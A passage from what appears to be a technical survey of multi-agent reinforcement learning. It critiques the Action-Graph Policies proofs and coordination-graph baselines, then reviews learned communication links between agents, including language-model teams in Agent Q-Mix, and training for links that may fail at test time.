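Independent Q-learning, VDN, DICG and two methods that factorise the policy, MACPF and FOP, fell between QMIX and DCG.

The limit is less general than the paper suggests, because it assumes that all agents follow the same rule. If the task were only to have exactly two agents act, with no signals, the team could appoint agents 1 and 2 and succeed every time, and the agents would still be independent. With signals, fixed roles do badly because the appointed pair is correct in only one round out of 15.

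For agents that cannot communicate, 32.9 per cent is still a reasonable benchmark. They can reach it if each acts when its signal is above 2/3, because when exactly two signals are above 2/3, those two are the highest. No agent can improve on this by changing only its own rule, but the calculation doesn't show whether several agents could do better by changing their rules together.

If communication gives every agent all six signals, each can work out whether it belongs to the top two, and the team succeeds every time with independent choices. VDN's additive values would be enough to learn this. When the other five agents choose at random, an agent's right action succeeds once in 32 rounds and its wrong action never does, so the values would favour the right action for every agent.

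AGP's context gives each agent access to these signals. If κᵢ contained just the second-highest signal, agent i would only have to compare that signal with its own. AGP's large lead over QMIX is therefore at least partly due to communication, which QMIX's agents lack. A fairer test would give the VDN and QMIX agents all six signals as input.

### What independence costs

The proofs in *Action-Graph Policies* are meant to show that the problem is more than missing information. Three of them use games in which no agent observes anything. The table gives the best average reward in these games and in a fourth one, added here for comparison:

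| Game | Each agent sees only its own observation | Agents also have AGP's context |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents must both name the side of a hidden coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two agents must choose the same action | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one of N agents must act | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1 sees the coin, and both must name its side | 1/2 | 1 |

In the hidden-coin game, the paper compares independent agents with a policy that knows the coin and earns 1. But AGP builds its context from the agents' observations, which don't include the coin. A central planner would also average 1/2.

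In the game of choosing the same action, independent policies can express optimal behaviour, because both agents can always choose action 0. The proof's claim that they cannot do so without risking a mismatch is therefore wrong. However, as with the hunters going left or right, they cannot mix the two solutions and still be sure to match.

The third game has the same flaw. The paper's ideal policy there picks the acting agent uniformly at random, and the paper measures how far independent policies are from it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The theorem gives a lower bound of log N on this divergence, or 1.79 for six agents, but the calculation in the proof gives a minimum of 0.91. In either case, the gap doesn't reduce the team's reward, because a team in which agent 1 always acts earns as much as one that picks the agent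 at random.

The proof matches the random policy by having AGP's network generate a shared random number that selects the agent. But the network's message passing is deterministic, so the same observations always give the same contexts, and the network would need an outside source of shared randomness. The agents in the experiments share networks, so they would also need something in their observations to tell them apart, such as an identity number. Without this, six agents with the same observations would all act with the same probability, and exactly one would act in at most 40 per cent of rounds.

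The fourth game repairs the main theorem because AGP can pass agent 1's observation to agent 2, which no independent policy can do. AGP therefore allows strictly more joint policies than independent agents, but only because it shares observations. Once the whole team's observations are fixed, the AGP agents' choices are independent.

A team that sees the full state can act optimally when its agents choose independently. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) extends this to partial observability, proving that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy in which each agent's action is a fixed function of its own history. A randomised policy amounts to picking one of these deterministic policies at random, so its average reward cannot exceed that of the best one. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo,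 Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for rewards that depend on the team's whole trajectory, provided that every agent knows the team's history.

Limited memory is an exception. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an example with two agents that have no memory and cannot tell two states apart. If each agent chooses between A and B by its own coin toss, the team loses R/2 per step on average, and no independent policy does better from every starting state. If a shared coin toss makes both choose A or both choose B, the average loss is zero. This exception does not fix the one-shot proofs, because agents in a one-shot problem have nothing to remember.

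The theory therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper makes, namely that a better value function cannot make up for information that agents lack when they act. If agents have that information, they can choose their actions separately and still act optimally, although training may fail to find those choices.

### Pairs are enough to pick the right two

DCG's 45.0 per cent is well above the calculated limit. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to stochastic policies, small samples and training signals that favour chance correlations. These explanations are weak because every method chose actions deterministically during evaluation, and training cannot raise a policy's performance above a true limit.

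DCG's communication is a more likely cause, since its agents share information before they act. The paper's main text compares AGP with DCG because both pass messages at test time, but its appendix treats coordination graphs as if each agent acted on its own utility alone.

An example in the appendix shows the difference. Two agents each have a utility of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. The payoff between them is 3 if both choose 0, −2 if they differ and 0 if both choose 1. If the agents consider only their utilities, both choose 1 and the team gets 2. With max-plus, agent 1 sends agent 2 a message with a value of 3 for agent 2's action 0 and 1 for its action 1. Agent 2 adds its own utilities, gets 3 for action 0 and 2 for action 1, and chooses 0. Agent 1 does the same, and the team gets 3, the best possible value.

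It remains possible that DCG fails in the Top-K game because pairwise payoffs cannot express the right choice, as they cannot express the parity reward. The rewards in this game are indeed not a sum over pairs, since one joint action out of 64 earns +1 and all the others earn −1. But to choose correctly, DCG only needs a function with its highest value in the right place. Let c be the number of agents that act, and take

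Q = −2(c − 2)² + Σ over pairs in which exactly one agent acts of (+1 if it has the higher signal, −1 if not)

The square contains only products of two actions, so this is a sum of utilities and pairwise payoffs. Apart from a constant of −8, each agent has a utility of 6 for acting, and each pair has the following payoffs:

| | Agent with lower signal acts | Agent with lower signal waits |
|---|---|---|
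| Agent with higher signal acts | −4 | 1 |
| Agent with higher signal waits | −1 | 0 |

For any given number of acting agents, the total is highest if they are the ones with the highest signals:

| Agents acting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2(c − 2)² | −8 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −8 | −18 | −32 |
| Most that the pairs can add | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Highest total | −8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | −13 | −32 |

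Only the two agents with the highest signals, acting together, reach the maximum of 8. Any other pair gets at most 6, because at least one of its agents acts while an agent with a higher signal waits. Each payoff depends only on the signals of its own two agents, and DCG's payoff network receives both. DCG can therefore represent a function that selects the right joint action for every set of six different signals.

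DCG's low score must come from learning or from the search. A complete graph of six agents has many cycles, so max-plus might miss the maximum. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report near-optimal choices on pairwise graphs of up to ten agents, using ten rounds of damped messages. Their result makes search errors of this size seem unlikely but does not rule them out with DCG's own payoffs. There are only 64 joint actions, so comparing max-plus with an exhaustive search would show whether the search caused the low score.

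Gupta and colleagues can fairly reply that a function DCG can represent is of little use if training does not find it. Under the same training conditions, AGP found a nearly perfect policy, while DCG succeeded less than half as often even though it also had access to the signals, at least in pairs. AGP can also handle rewards that depend on more than two agents at once, because a context can combine all the observations. It does this in one parallel calculation, without a search that may fail and without making agents decide one after another.

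This supports AGP as a practical design more strongly than the proofs do. Evidence that the action nodes matter would make the case more convincing. DICG is the closest comparison because one of its versions also mixes observations through attention, and DICG did no better than DCG. However, *Action-Graph Policies* does not specify which version it used. The survey of graph-based communication lists DICG as a method without communication at test time, which is true only of the version with the graph in its critic.

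### The penalty variant and the ablations

A second version of the game adds a penalty of 0.5 if two agents whose signals differ by less than 0.1 both act. The right joint action stays the same, because it still earns at least 0.5 and every other joint action earns −1 or less. But the top two signals are that close in 47 per cent of rounds, so the right joint action often incurs the penalty.

Unlike the original game, this one can cause relative overgeneralisation even if every agent knows all the signals. For example, a top-two agent may have one teammate whose signal is within 0.1 of its own. While the others choose at random, acting instead of waiting gains this agent an average of 2 × 1/32 = 0.06 from the chance of success but loses it an average of 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 in penalties, so waiting looks better.

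AGP still succeeded in about 96 per cent of rounds, while the other methods did considerably worse than before. This is the more interesting of the two results because AGP's values have no term for a teammate's chosen action, so it has no obvious protection against the failure. Perhaps the network learned to act correctly when the signals were far apart and carried this over to rounds where they were close. Its partners would then have become more reliable, making it worthwhile to act in the close rounds too. The paper instead argues that attention between actions captures the conflict directly, but it tests neither explanation.

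Gupta and colleagues also trained three altered versions of AGP on both games:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No attention between different agents' actions | About the same as independent agents |
| No action graph, own observation only | About the same as independent agents |
| Policy-gradient training instead of Q-learning | Similar to the full method |

The last row suggests that AGP's advantage does not depend on the training algorithm. The other two rows show that links between agents are essential and that extra network capacity cannot replace them. However, both of those versions also remove the only route for signals between agents, so they cannot separate the benefit of modelling actions from the benefit of sharing observations. A version with one node per agent would separate the two, because it would keep the communication and drop the action nodes.

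The attention maps have the same ambiguity. In the original game, some heads compared an agent's own two actions, and others linked the "act" nodes of different agents. With the penalty, "act" nodes attended more to other agents' "wait" nodes. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a learned model of which actions conflict. But both of an agent's nodes contain its signal, so attention to either one could be a way to read that signal.

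### Six particle environments

Gupta and colleagues then tested AGP on six tasks in which agents move around a two-dimensional plane over many steps. They trained each method for up to two million steps with five seeds, and AGP had the highest final return on all six. On Reference, Push and Speaker Listener, its return was the highest from early in training onward. On World-Comm and Tag, it improved at about the same rate as the other methods at first and surpassed them later.

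Sharing observations makes several of these tasks much easier. In Speaker Listener, the agent that sees the target is supposed to develop a code to tell the other where to move. With AGP, the listener's context can contain the speaker's observation, including the target, so the agents may not need a code. Reference, World-Comm and Crypto also give some agents information that others need.

Push and Tag are better tests of coordinated action. As the paper describes them, agents in Push must move a heavy object together, and pursuers in Tag must cut off an opponent's escape routes. AGP's lead on these tasks is harder to attribute to a single hidden fact, although knowing what teammates see would still help. The paper also describes the agents' actions as continuous, which AGP as defined cannot handle because it needs a separate node for each action. The experiments presumably used a fixed list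 of movements, since the paper leaves continuous actions to future work.

Three months later, the same five researchers described the problem differently. In *SACHI*, Gupta and colleagues attribute coordination failures to an "information bottleneck", in which each agent holds only a fragment of what the team needs to know. They address it with attention between agents, with no nodes for actions. The bottleneck account fits the Top-K game better than the earlier one, because each agent in that game lacks the other five signals.

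## Communication links learned together with the policy

Action-Graph Policies and SACHI both let information from every agent reach every other agent at each step. On a radio network, this may use too much power and bandwidth and cause too much interference between messages. A team can instead learn which agents should send messages to which while it learns how to act. Removing one of these links gives the receiving agent less information when it chooses an action but, unlike removing an edge from a coordination graph, does not change the terms of Q.

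A link is either on or off, which makes it awkward to train. A tiny change to the network's weights usually leaves the link unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero. One remedy is to treat the link as an action and reinforce it when the reward is good. Another is to replace the on-off choice with a smooth approximation during training.

### Gates that decide when to speak

In CommNet, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2016, every agent broadcasts a summary of its history and receives the average of its teammates' summaries. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, gave each agent a gate. In their method, IC3Net, agent i receives

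cᵢ = C · 1/(N − 1) · Σⱼ gⱼ hⱼ, summed over all other agents j

where hⱼ is agent j's summary, gⱼ is 1 if its gate is open and 0 if not, and C is a learned matrix. A small network sets each gate at every step, so the links change with the situation. But an agent speaks either to everybody or to nobody. Five agents therefore have only 2⁵ = 32 possible link sets, while separate decisions on their 20 one-way links would allow more than a million.

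IC3Net trains the gates with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. It samples whether each gate is open or closed and makes that choice more likely if a high reward follows. No gradient has to pass through the gate, but the learning signal is noisy because the reward also depends on everything else that happened.

In a predator–prey task, predators that competed for reward learned to stop sending messages once they had reached the prey, while those that shared the reward sent messages almost all the time. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the gates open in cooperative tasks, which also speeds up training. A team that shares its reward and isn't penalised for sending messages has little reason to be silent. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises the gate as a black box with no explicit measure of what the agents are uncertain about.

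### One graph for the whole task

*Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen et al., 2024) learns a single graph and uses it in every state. The method, CommFormer, stores a score αᵢⱼ for every pair of agents. During training, it adds random noise to the scores and turns on the k links with the highest totals for each agent. This is a version of the Gumbel-Max trick, with a smooth approximation of the selection that lets gradients reach the scores. After training, CommFormer removes the noise and keeps the top k links for each agent permanently.

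The scores and the network's other weights depend on each other, because a link is useful only if the receiver has learned to use the message. CommFormer therefore alternates between one gradient step on the weights and one on the scores, using different episodes for each, without waiting for either to converge.

The rest of the network resembles the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), so agents choose in order and the links also carry actions already chosen. With 40 per cent of the links, CommFormer won as often as with all of them on ten of 14 StarCraft maps. On eight of those ten, however, MAPPO already won at least 93 per cent of battles without any messages, which left the links little to contribute. These are the win rates, in per cent, on the other four maps and on *MMM2*:

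| Map | CommFormer, 40% of links | CommFormer, all links | MAT | MAPPO, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *5m_vs_6m* | 89.6 | 93.8 | 81.3 | 88.2 |
| *27m_vs_30m* | 96.9 | 100 | 80.2 | 93.1 |
| *6h_vs_8z* | 96.9 | 100 | 93.8 | 88.4 |
| *3s5z_vs_3s6z* | 87.5 | 100 | 79.2 | 84.3 |
| *MMM2* | 100 | 100 | 96.9 | 81.8 |

MAT gives every agent access to all observations, yet it did worse than CommFormer, whether CommFormer used 40 per cent of the links or all of them. Much of CommFormer's lead must therefore come from the network or its training rather than the choice of links. When Hu and colleagues varied the number of links, one link per agent was enough to win every battle on *1c3s5z*, but harder maps and larger teams needed more.

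A permanent graph requires no decisions about links at test time, but its links cannot change in response to events. A follow-up, *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024), adds a gate that lets each agent decide, based on its current observations, whether to receive messages. This version performed about as well as the original in most scenarios.

### The diffusion value function

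Neither IC3Net nor CommFormer uses the task's structure to work out which link contributed to a reward. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) starts from an influence graph, which the designer must know in advance. This graph has an arrow from agent i to agent j if i's state or action affects j's reward or next state, and every agent also has an arrow to itself. Each agent earns its own reward, and the team's reward is the average of these.

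The diffusion value function gives each agent a share of the rewards it may have influenced:

V_D(S) = E[ Σₜ Γᵗ⁺¹ Rᵗ ], with Γ = γ A D⁻¹

Rᵗ lists the agents' rewards at step t. The matrix A has a 1 in entry (i, j) if agent i influences agent j, and D contains the number of agents that influence each agent. Multiplying Rᵗ by A D⁻¹ divides each agent's reward equally among the agents that influence it. Each further multiplication divides the resulting shares in the same way.

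Suppose three agents on the line 1–2–3 influence their neighbours, and agent 3 earns a reward of 6. Before discounting, the shares are as follows:

| When agent 3 earns the reward | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| One step later | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two steps later | 1.33 | 2.58 | 2.08 |

Agent 1 gets no credit for an immediate reward because it could not have affected that reward. The shares always add up to 6, so the average of the agents' diffusion values equals the ordinary value of the team's policy.

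Crediting each agent in full with every reward it could have influenced would be simpler, but the number of agents within reach can grow exponentially with time. On an infinite tree-like graph where each agent has three connections, including one to itself, the total credit becomes infinite once γ reaches one half. With a constant reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the diffusion value is only 99.

Rashwan and colleagues use this function as the critic in an actor–critic method called DA2C. The method makes an agent's action more likely if that agent's diffusion value is higher than predicted. The critic estimates the value of states rather than combinations of actions, so the method has no payoffs and does not search for the best joint action. The printed formula for comparing outcomes over several steps discounts the rewards but does not spread them. This contradicts the one-step version and is presumably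 a misprint.

The paper proves that if every agent's diffusion value rises, so does the team's value. This follows from the averaging, but it does not cover cases where one agent gains by lowering the others' values. Suppose a central agent and nine outer agents influence each other. Ten agents influence the centre, counting itself, so an outer agent gets a tenth of the centre's reward but half of its own. If an action lowers the outer agent's reward by 1 and raises the centre's by 3, the team's total reward rises by 2, but the outer agent's share changes by −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so training discourages the action. Rashwan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a global optimum.

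### Dropping links that cost too much

The same paper introduces the Learned DropEdge GNN, a graph neural network that decides at every step which of its possible links to use. Node i sends a message to neighbour j with probability

λ(Iᵢ, Eᵢⱼ)

where Iᵢ summarises what node i has observed and Eᵢⱼ is a memory of earlier messages on that link. The network samples each link separately, so a node can speak to one neighbour and ignore another. As in IC3Net, training reinforces the sampled choices instead of passing a gradient through them.

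The diffusion value function accounts for the later effects of these choices. For the tasks with message costs, Rashwan and colleagues treat each possible link as an agent that chooses whether to send a message. The link i→j influences the link j→k because node j can use what it receives from i when deciding whether to send to k. Rewards therefore spread back along the routes that information can take, so an early message can get credit for a later one. Messages also cause interference, but including this in the influence graph would make the graph too dense, so the method accounts for it only roughly, by first averaging rewards over neighbouring nodes.

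Sending a message uses power from the start but brings no benefit until the receiver has learned to use it, so agents can learn never to send one. To prevent this, Rashwan and colleagues gave agents a bonus for each message early in training and gradually reduced it to zero.

The decisions may be less local than the paper suggests. After node i sends a message to node j, the link updates its memory from both nodes' summaries, and node i uses that memory for its next decision. Node j therefore seems to need to send its summary back, but the formula for power use counts only the outgoing message.

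### Firefighting, colouring and transmit power

In every task, Rashwan and colleagues compared DA2C with other critics that trained the same kind of policy. The firefighting task resembles the one-shot game but is much larger, with 5,000 firefighters and 10,000 homes. One firefighter lowers a home's fire by one level, two or more put it out completely, and fires spread between neighbouring homes. The average fire level was 2.64 with the diffusion critic, 2.71 with a critic that counts the rewards of direct neighbours, 2.96 with one that counts only the agent's own reward, and 2.98 with a single critic for the whole team. Most of the improvement came from including the neighbours, and diffusion over longer distances reduced the fire level by a further 3 per cent.

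In graph colouring, 5,000 nodes each choose a set of colours. A node receives a reward of 1 for each colour, minus a penalty for each one that a neighbour also uses. Nodes in similar positions would otherwise make the same choice, so each node also observes a random number to help break the tie. The average reward was 2.2 with the diffusion critic and 2.0 without a critic. Messages carried no penalty and every link stayed on, so this result is only about the critic. The paper's figures label the penalty as one for passing messages, but in this task it applies to clashing colours.

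Only the two transmit-power tasks test learned links. Up to 50 pairs of radio transmitters and receivers choose how strongly to transmit. More power improves a pair's own signal but interferes with its neighbours, and each message adds to the sender's power use. One task rewards the quality of service, and the other divides that quality by the power used. These are the mean rewards over all the message costs tested:

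| Links and training | Service quality | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Learned links, diffusion critic | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| Learned links, no critic | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| All links on | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| All links off | 0.27 | 2.4 |

Learned links with the diffusion critic earned about 7 and 11 per cent more than using every link. The paper's headline gain of "up to 11%" is the improvement over other critics, not over using every link. Without a critic, learned links did worse on service quality than either fixed option, so choosing links was harmful on that task until the training signal was good enough.

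The averages probably overstate the advantage of learned links. Sending every message should work well when the cost per message is low, and sending none is best when it is very high. A designer who knew the cost could pick the better option each time and do at least as well on average as either row for fixed links. Rashwan and colleagues plot reward against the cost of a message, not the number of messages sent, so their results do not show how many links the agents needed to reach a given reward.

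### Agent Q-Mix: links between language models

Teams of language models face the same choice, with the cost measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, use QMIX to choose the links. Three models work on a problem for two or three rounds, and a fourth then combines their answers. In each round, every one of the three picks one of six communication actions:

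| Action | Links it creates |
|---|---|
| Work alone | None |
| Broadcast | To every other agent |
| Query | To one chosen agent |
| Aggregate | From every other agent to this one |
| Verify | To the next agent |
| Debate | In both directions with one partner |

The combined choices define the graph for that round. A graph neural network and a recurrent network estimate the value of each agent's six actions, and QMIX's mixing network combines the values of the chosen ones. Training does not change the language models. It needs no gradient through a link, because Q-learning learns the value of each communication action. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the reward for a correct answer was 1.25, and the penalty for using 10,000 tokens or more was 0.10. The method then runs the agents in an order that follows the links, but two agents in a debate each depend on the other, so the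 software needs another rule to break such cycles.

Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy for coding, reasoning and mathematics, with only 15 problems for each. On seven benchmarks, the average accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 48.7 | 52.7 |
| Debate among models, fixed links | 55.5 | 54.0 |
| Best earlier method with learned links | 60.4 | 62.8 |
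| Best commercial framework | 68.6 | 64.9 |
| Agent Q-Mix | 72.7 | 66.9 |

Some of Agent Q-Mix's leads rest on few questions. Its ten-point lead on the HMMT mathematics competition is three problems out of 30, and its lead on Humanity's Last Exam, 20.8 against 19.2 per cent, is four questions out of 250. Its token savings are larger. On the reasoning benchmark MMLU-Pro, it used 112,000 tokens in total, while most other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. When one of the three agents deliberately gave wrong answers on this benchmark, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, compared with 10 points for the AutoGen framework.

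It is less clear that adapting the links caused these gains. The trained policy mostly chose to broadcast on mathematics problems and often to work alone on coding problems. A fixed rule that links all agents for mathematics and none for coding might do nearly as well. The ablations vary the weight on accuracy and the number of agents, training problems and rounds, but they do not replace the learned links with a fixed graph in the same system. The methods in the table also differ in their prompts and in how they combine answers.

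### Can QMIX value a link that needs both ends?

Suppose a link between agents A and B works only if both open it. A working link leads to a correct answer worth 1, and each agent that opens its end pays 0.1:

| | B opens | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A opens | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| A stays silent | −0.1 | 0 |

This is the two-hunter game with different numbers, so QMIX cannot represent the values exactly. Its ranking of opening and silence cannot depend on what the other agent does.

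A monotonic fit can still rank the working link highest. If it ranks opening above silence, the best fit gives lone openings and mutual silence the same value, slightly below zero, which is a small error. If it ranks silence higher, it must give the working link the same value as lone openings. That error is large, but it counts only when both agents open. When each agent opens independently with probability q, the best monotonic fit favours the working link if q is above about 2.3 per cent, while an additive fit needs q above 10 per cent.

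Agent Q-Mix first chooses among its six actions at random, so each comes up about 17 per cent of the time. By the end of training, exploration picks any given action less than 1 per cent of the time. Training with a monotonic mixture could therefore find such a link early, but would probably miss it if the agents had already settled on not communicating. The calculation assumes a single decision and a perfect fit, so real training could fail sooner.

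Agent Q-Mix avoids the simplest form of this problem because one agent's decision to debate opens the link in both directions. Other choices can still depend on each other. If a second broadcast would only waste tokens, an agent should broadcast only when its teammate does not, and a monotonic mixture cannot represent this either. Jiang and colleagues prove that their training converges to the optimum, but they assume that the true values are monotonic, which excludes both cases.

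### Do learned links beat simple fixed ones?

A fair test would compare learned and fixed links in the same system with the same number of messages. Hu and colleagues came fairly close by training CommFormer with random graphs fixed before training. Its win rates varied widely from one random graph to another, while the learned graph did consistently well. The choice of links clearly matters, but random graphs are a weak baseline because a designer would at least consider which units fight together.

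Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, counted the messages of several methods on two hunting tasks with five agents. Their own method learns a directed graph without cycles, so information passes from earlier agents to later ones:

| Method | Identical agents: steps | Identical agents: messages | Mixed roles: steps | Mixed roles: messages |
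|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 25.6 | 343 | 52.6 | 842 |
| MAGIC | 13.5 | 331 | 38.8 | 1,257 |
| HetNet | 14.3 | 249 | 25.9 | 435 |
| MAT, decentralised version | 30.1 | 602 | 73.6 | 1,529 |
| Learned acyclic graph | 16.3 | 98 | 20.4 | 138 |

With identical agents, the acyclic graph used about six of a possible 20 messages per step, and the hunt took slightly longer than with MAGIC or HetNet. With mixed roles, it was the fastest method and used the least communication. These results compare whole methods, but the paper also tested the effect of agent order by shuffling it while keeping the number of links the same. Shuffling made little difference to identical agents but slowed the mixed team considerably. This is good evidence that learning who should speak first helps when agents have different roles, unless the order was shuffled after training, in which case the slowdown may have come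 from the agents being unused to the new links.

The results are less certain when measured by success per message, another way to adjust for the amount of communication. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025) reports that, in a traffic task with five cars, IC3Net's success per message was 36 per cent higher than that of CommNet, which keeps every link on. But MAGIC also ran with every link on and beat CommNet by 17 per cent, so the ratio depends on how agents process messages as well as on how many they send.

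*Graph-GRPO* (Cang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of learned and fixed graphs for language models. The method draws 16 graphs for each training question and makes a link more likely if the graphs containing it succeed more often than average. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, the average accuracy on six benchmarks was 82.2 per cent with all links, 83.4 with a tree, 84.5 with a chain, 85.3 with random links and 92.5 with learned links. More communication was clearly not better here, and random links beat all three regular graphs. Learned links gave the most accurate answers, but the comparison does not adjust for the number of messages or tokens used.

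Exponential graphs would be a more demanding baseline. *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) numbers the agents around a circle and links each one to those 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away. Any distance is a sum of such jumps, so with 1,024 agents and ten links each, a message can get from any agent to any other in at most ten steps. A version that sends fewer messages uses one of the ten links at a time and still reaches everyone in ten steps. If each agent instead sent its one message per step to the next agent on the circle, reaching everyone would take 1,023 steps. *Cayley Graph Optimization for Scalable Multi-Agent Communication Topologies* (2026) builds on the same idea by searching for better regular graphs.

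Such a graph does not have to be learned, and its number of links per agent grows only with the logarithm of the team size. Hu, Rashwan and Cang and their colleagues did not include an exponential graph among the fixed graphs they compared with learned links. The only nearest-neighbour pattern they tested was the chain in *Graph-GRPO*, which links each agent to the next. The chain gave less accurate answers than learned links, but that comparison does not adjust for resource use. The three sets of results favour learned links over random ones, and over using every link when messages take up significant resources, but they do not show whether learning beats a well-chosen regular pattern with the same number of messages. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) reviewed 29 publications and found no communication method that was best for every problem.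 Wittner calls for standard benchmarks that measure resource use across the whole system as well as success at the task.

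## Hybrid execution: fewer links at test time than in training

A team that learns to use its links in a simulator may have fewer of them at test time. Radio messages can fail to arrive, and a designer may use fewer links to save power or bandwidth. Sending messages in a simulator takes almost no resources, so many methods give agents extra information during training. These methods differ in how they prepare the agents to act without it.

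The table lists the main arrangements, with one system for each. Earlier sections described CommFormer and DICG. TACO comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*; MACPF from Wang, Ye and Lu (2022), *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*; and MARO from Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

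| System | Communication in training | Communication at test time |
|---|---|---|
| CommFormer | A learned set of links | The same links |
| DICG, critic-only version | Links inside the critic | None, because the team discards the critic |
| TACO | Messages whose weight falls gradually to zero | None |
| MACPF | Each agent sees the actions of earlier agents | None, because separate policies take over |
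| MARO | All links | Whichever links happen to work |

Agents can also share past experiences instead of current observations. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024) let each agent learn separately but share about a tenth of its experiences, the ones its value estimates predicted least accurately. The other agents add these to their training data. Sharing this selection worked better than sharing everything. The policies never take a message as input, so they are unaffected when communication stops. However, the agents must be interchangeable, or one agent's experiences would be of little use to another.

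### Why full links in training can hurt

Suppose a lookout always sees which bank of a river an animal is on and radios this to a hunter. The hunter can also hear the animal, and guesses the correct bank from the sound alone 80 per cent of the time. The team earns a reward of 1 if the hunter goes to the correct bank and 0 otherwise.

Let m be the message, which is +1 for the left bank, −1 for the right and 0 if nothing arrives. Let s be the hunter's own guess, +1 or −1. The hunter goes left if

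w₁m + w₂s

is positive, right if it is negative, and picks a bank at random if it is zero.

If the radio always works in training, the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 earn the full reward, so the hunter doesn't need to learn to use its hearing. If the radio then fails, the hunter can only pick at random. A hunter trained without a radio learns to follow its own guess. If the radio fails at random during training, the hunter can learn weights such as w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, with which it follows the message if there is one and its hearing otherwise.

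| Radio in training | Success if the radio works | Success if it fails | Average over all reliabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fails at random | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The hunter trained with a perfect radio does better than the one trained without a radio only if the radio works more than 60 per cent of the time at test time. The radio-trained hunter's policy has the same form as the best policy, so its poor performance comes from what it experienced during training.

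### A team that does not know which links will work

Santos and colleagues call their setting hybrid execution. The agents must act well at any level of communication, from none to complete, without knowing the level in advance. The formal model is a Dec-POMDP with an added communication matrix C, where

Cᵢⱼ = the probability that agent i receives agent j's observation at a given time step

If C has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each agent sees only its own observation. If every entry is 1, everyone sees everything. The matrix comes from a distribution that the agents do not know, and the aim is to maximise the average return over it:

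J(π) = E over C of [ expected return of π when the links follow C ]

For any single known matrix, the link failures could be treated as part of what the agents observe, and an ordinary algorithm could train for them. The difficulty is finding one policy that works for all matrices. The agents also do not control when they communicate or what they send, whereas agents in IC3Net learn when to communicate.

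In the main experiments, all links in an episode have the same reliability p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If links fail independently and p = 0.5, an agent with two teammates receives both their observations in about a quarter of time steps.

### MARO: predicting what did not arrive

MARO trains each agent's policy on the observations of the whole team. Alongside the policies it trains a recurrent network to predict how every agent's observation will change by the next step:

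next observations = current observations + predicted change

The network outputs a Gaussian distribution for each change, and training makes the changes that occurred more likely. At test time, every agent runs its own copy of the network on the observations it receives and fills gaps with predictions, which feed into the next prediction. For example, if a teammate was last seen at position 3 and moves half a unit per step, the agent would place it at 4 after two missed messages. Errors can build up when no messages arrive for a long time, but a single message corrects the estimate.

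Santos and colleagues compared MARO with several ways of handling missing observations:

- **Own observations only.** The agents never use links, in training or afterwards.
- **Full links, then zeros.** The policies train on all observations, and zeros replace the missing ones at test time.
- **Communication dropout.** Training also replaces teammates' observations with zeros at random, with a new reliability p drawn between 0 and 1. Kim, Cho and Sung proposed this idea in 2019 as message dropout.
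- **Dropout with flags.** An extra input marks which observations are missing. Without it, a row of zeros could also mean that a teammate is standing still in the centre of the map.

They also measured how well the team does if all links always work.

### Tasks that need communication

Links matter only if agents lack something that their teammates know, and several standard tasks fail this test. In Simple Spread, where every agent already sees all its teammates and landmarks, QMIX scored −380.2 without links and −373.8 with all of them. On an 8 × 8 version of a foraging task, it scored 0.98 without links and 0.97 with them. Santos and colleagues left such tasks out and designed new ones:

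- In HearSee, two agents must both reach a landmark. One knows where the landmark is but not its own position. The other sees both agents but not the landmark.
- In SpreadXY-2, two agents must cover two landmarks. One sees the horizontal positions of both agents and the other sees the vertical positions. SpreadXY-4 has two such pairs.
- In SpreadBlindfold, three agents must cover three landmarks without seeing one another.

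They added Speaker Listener and a larger foraging task on a 15 × 15 grid. The choice suits a study of failing links, but it makes the results overstate how much communication matters in a typical benchmark.

### What happens when links fail

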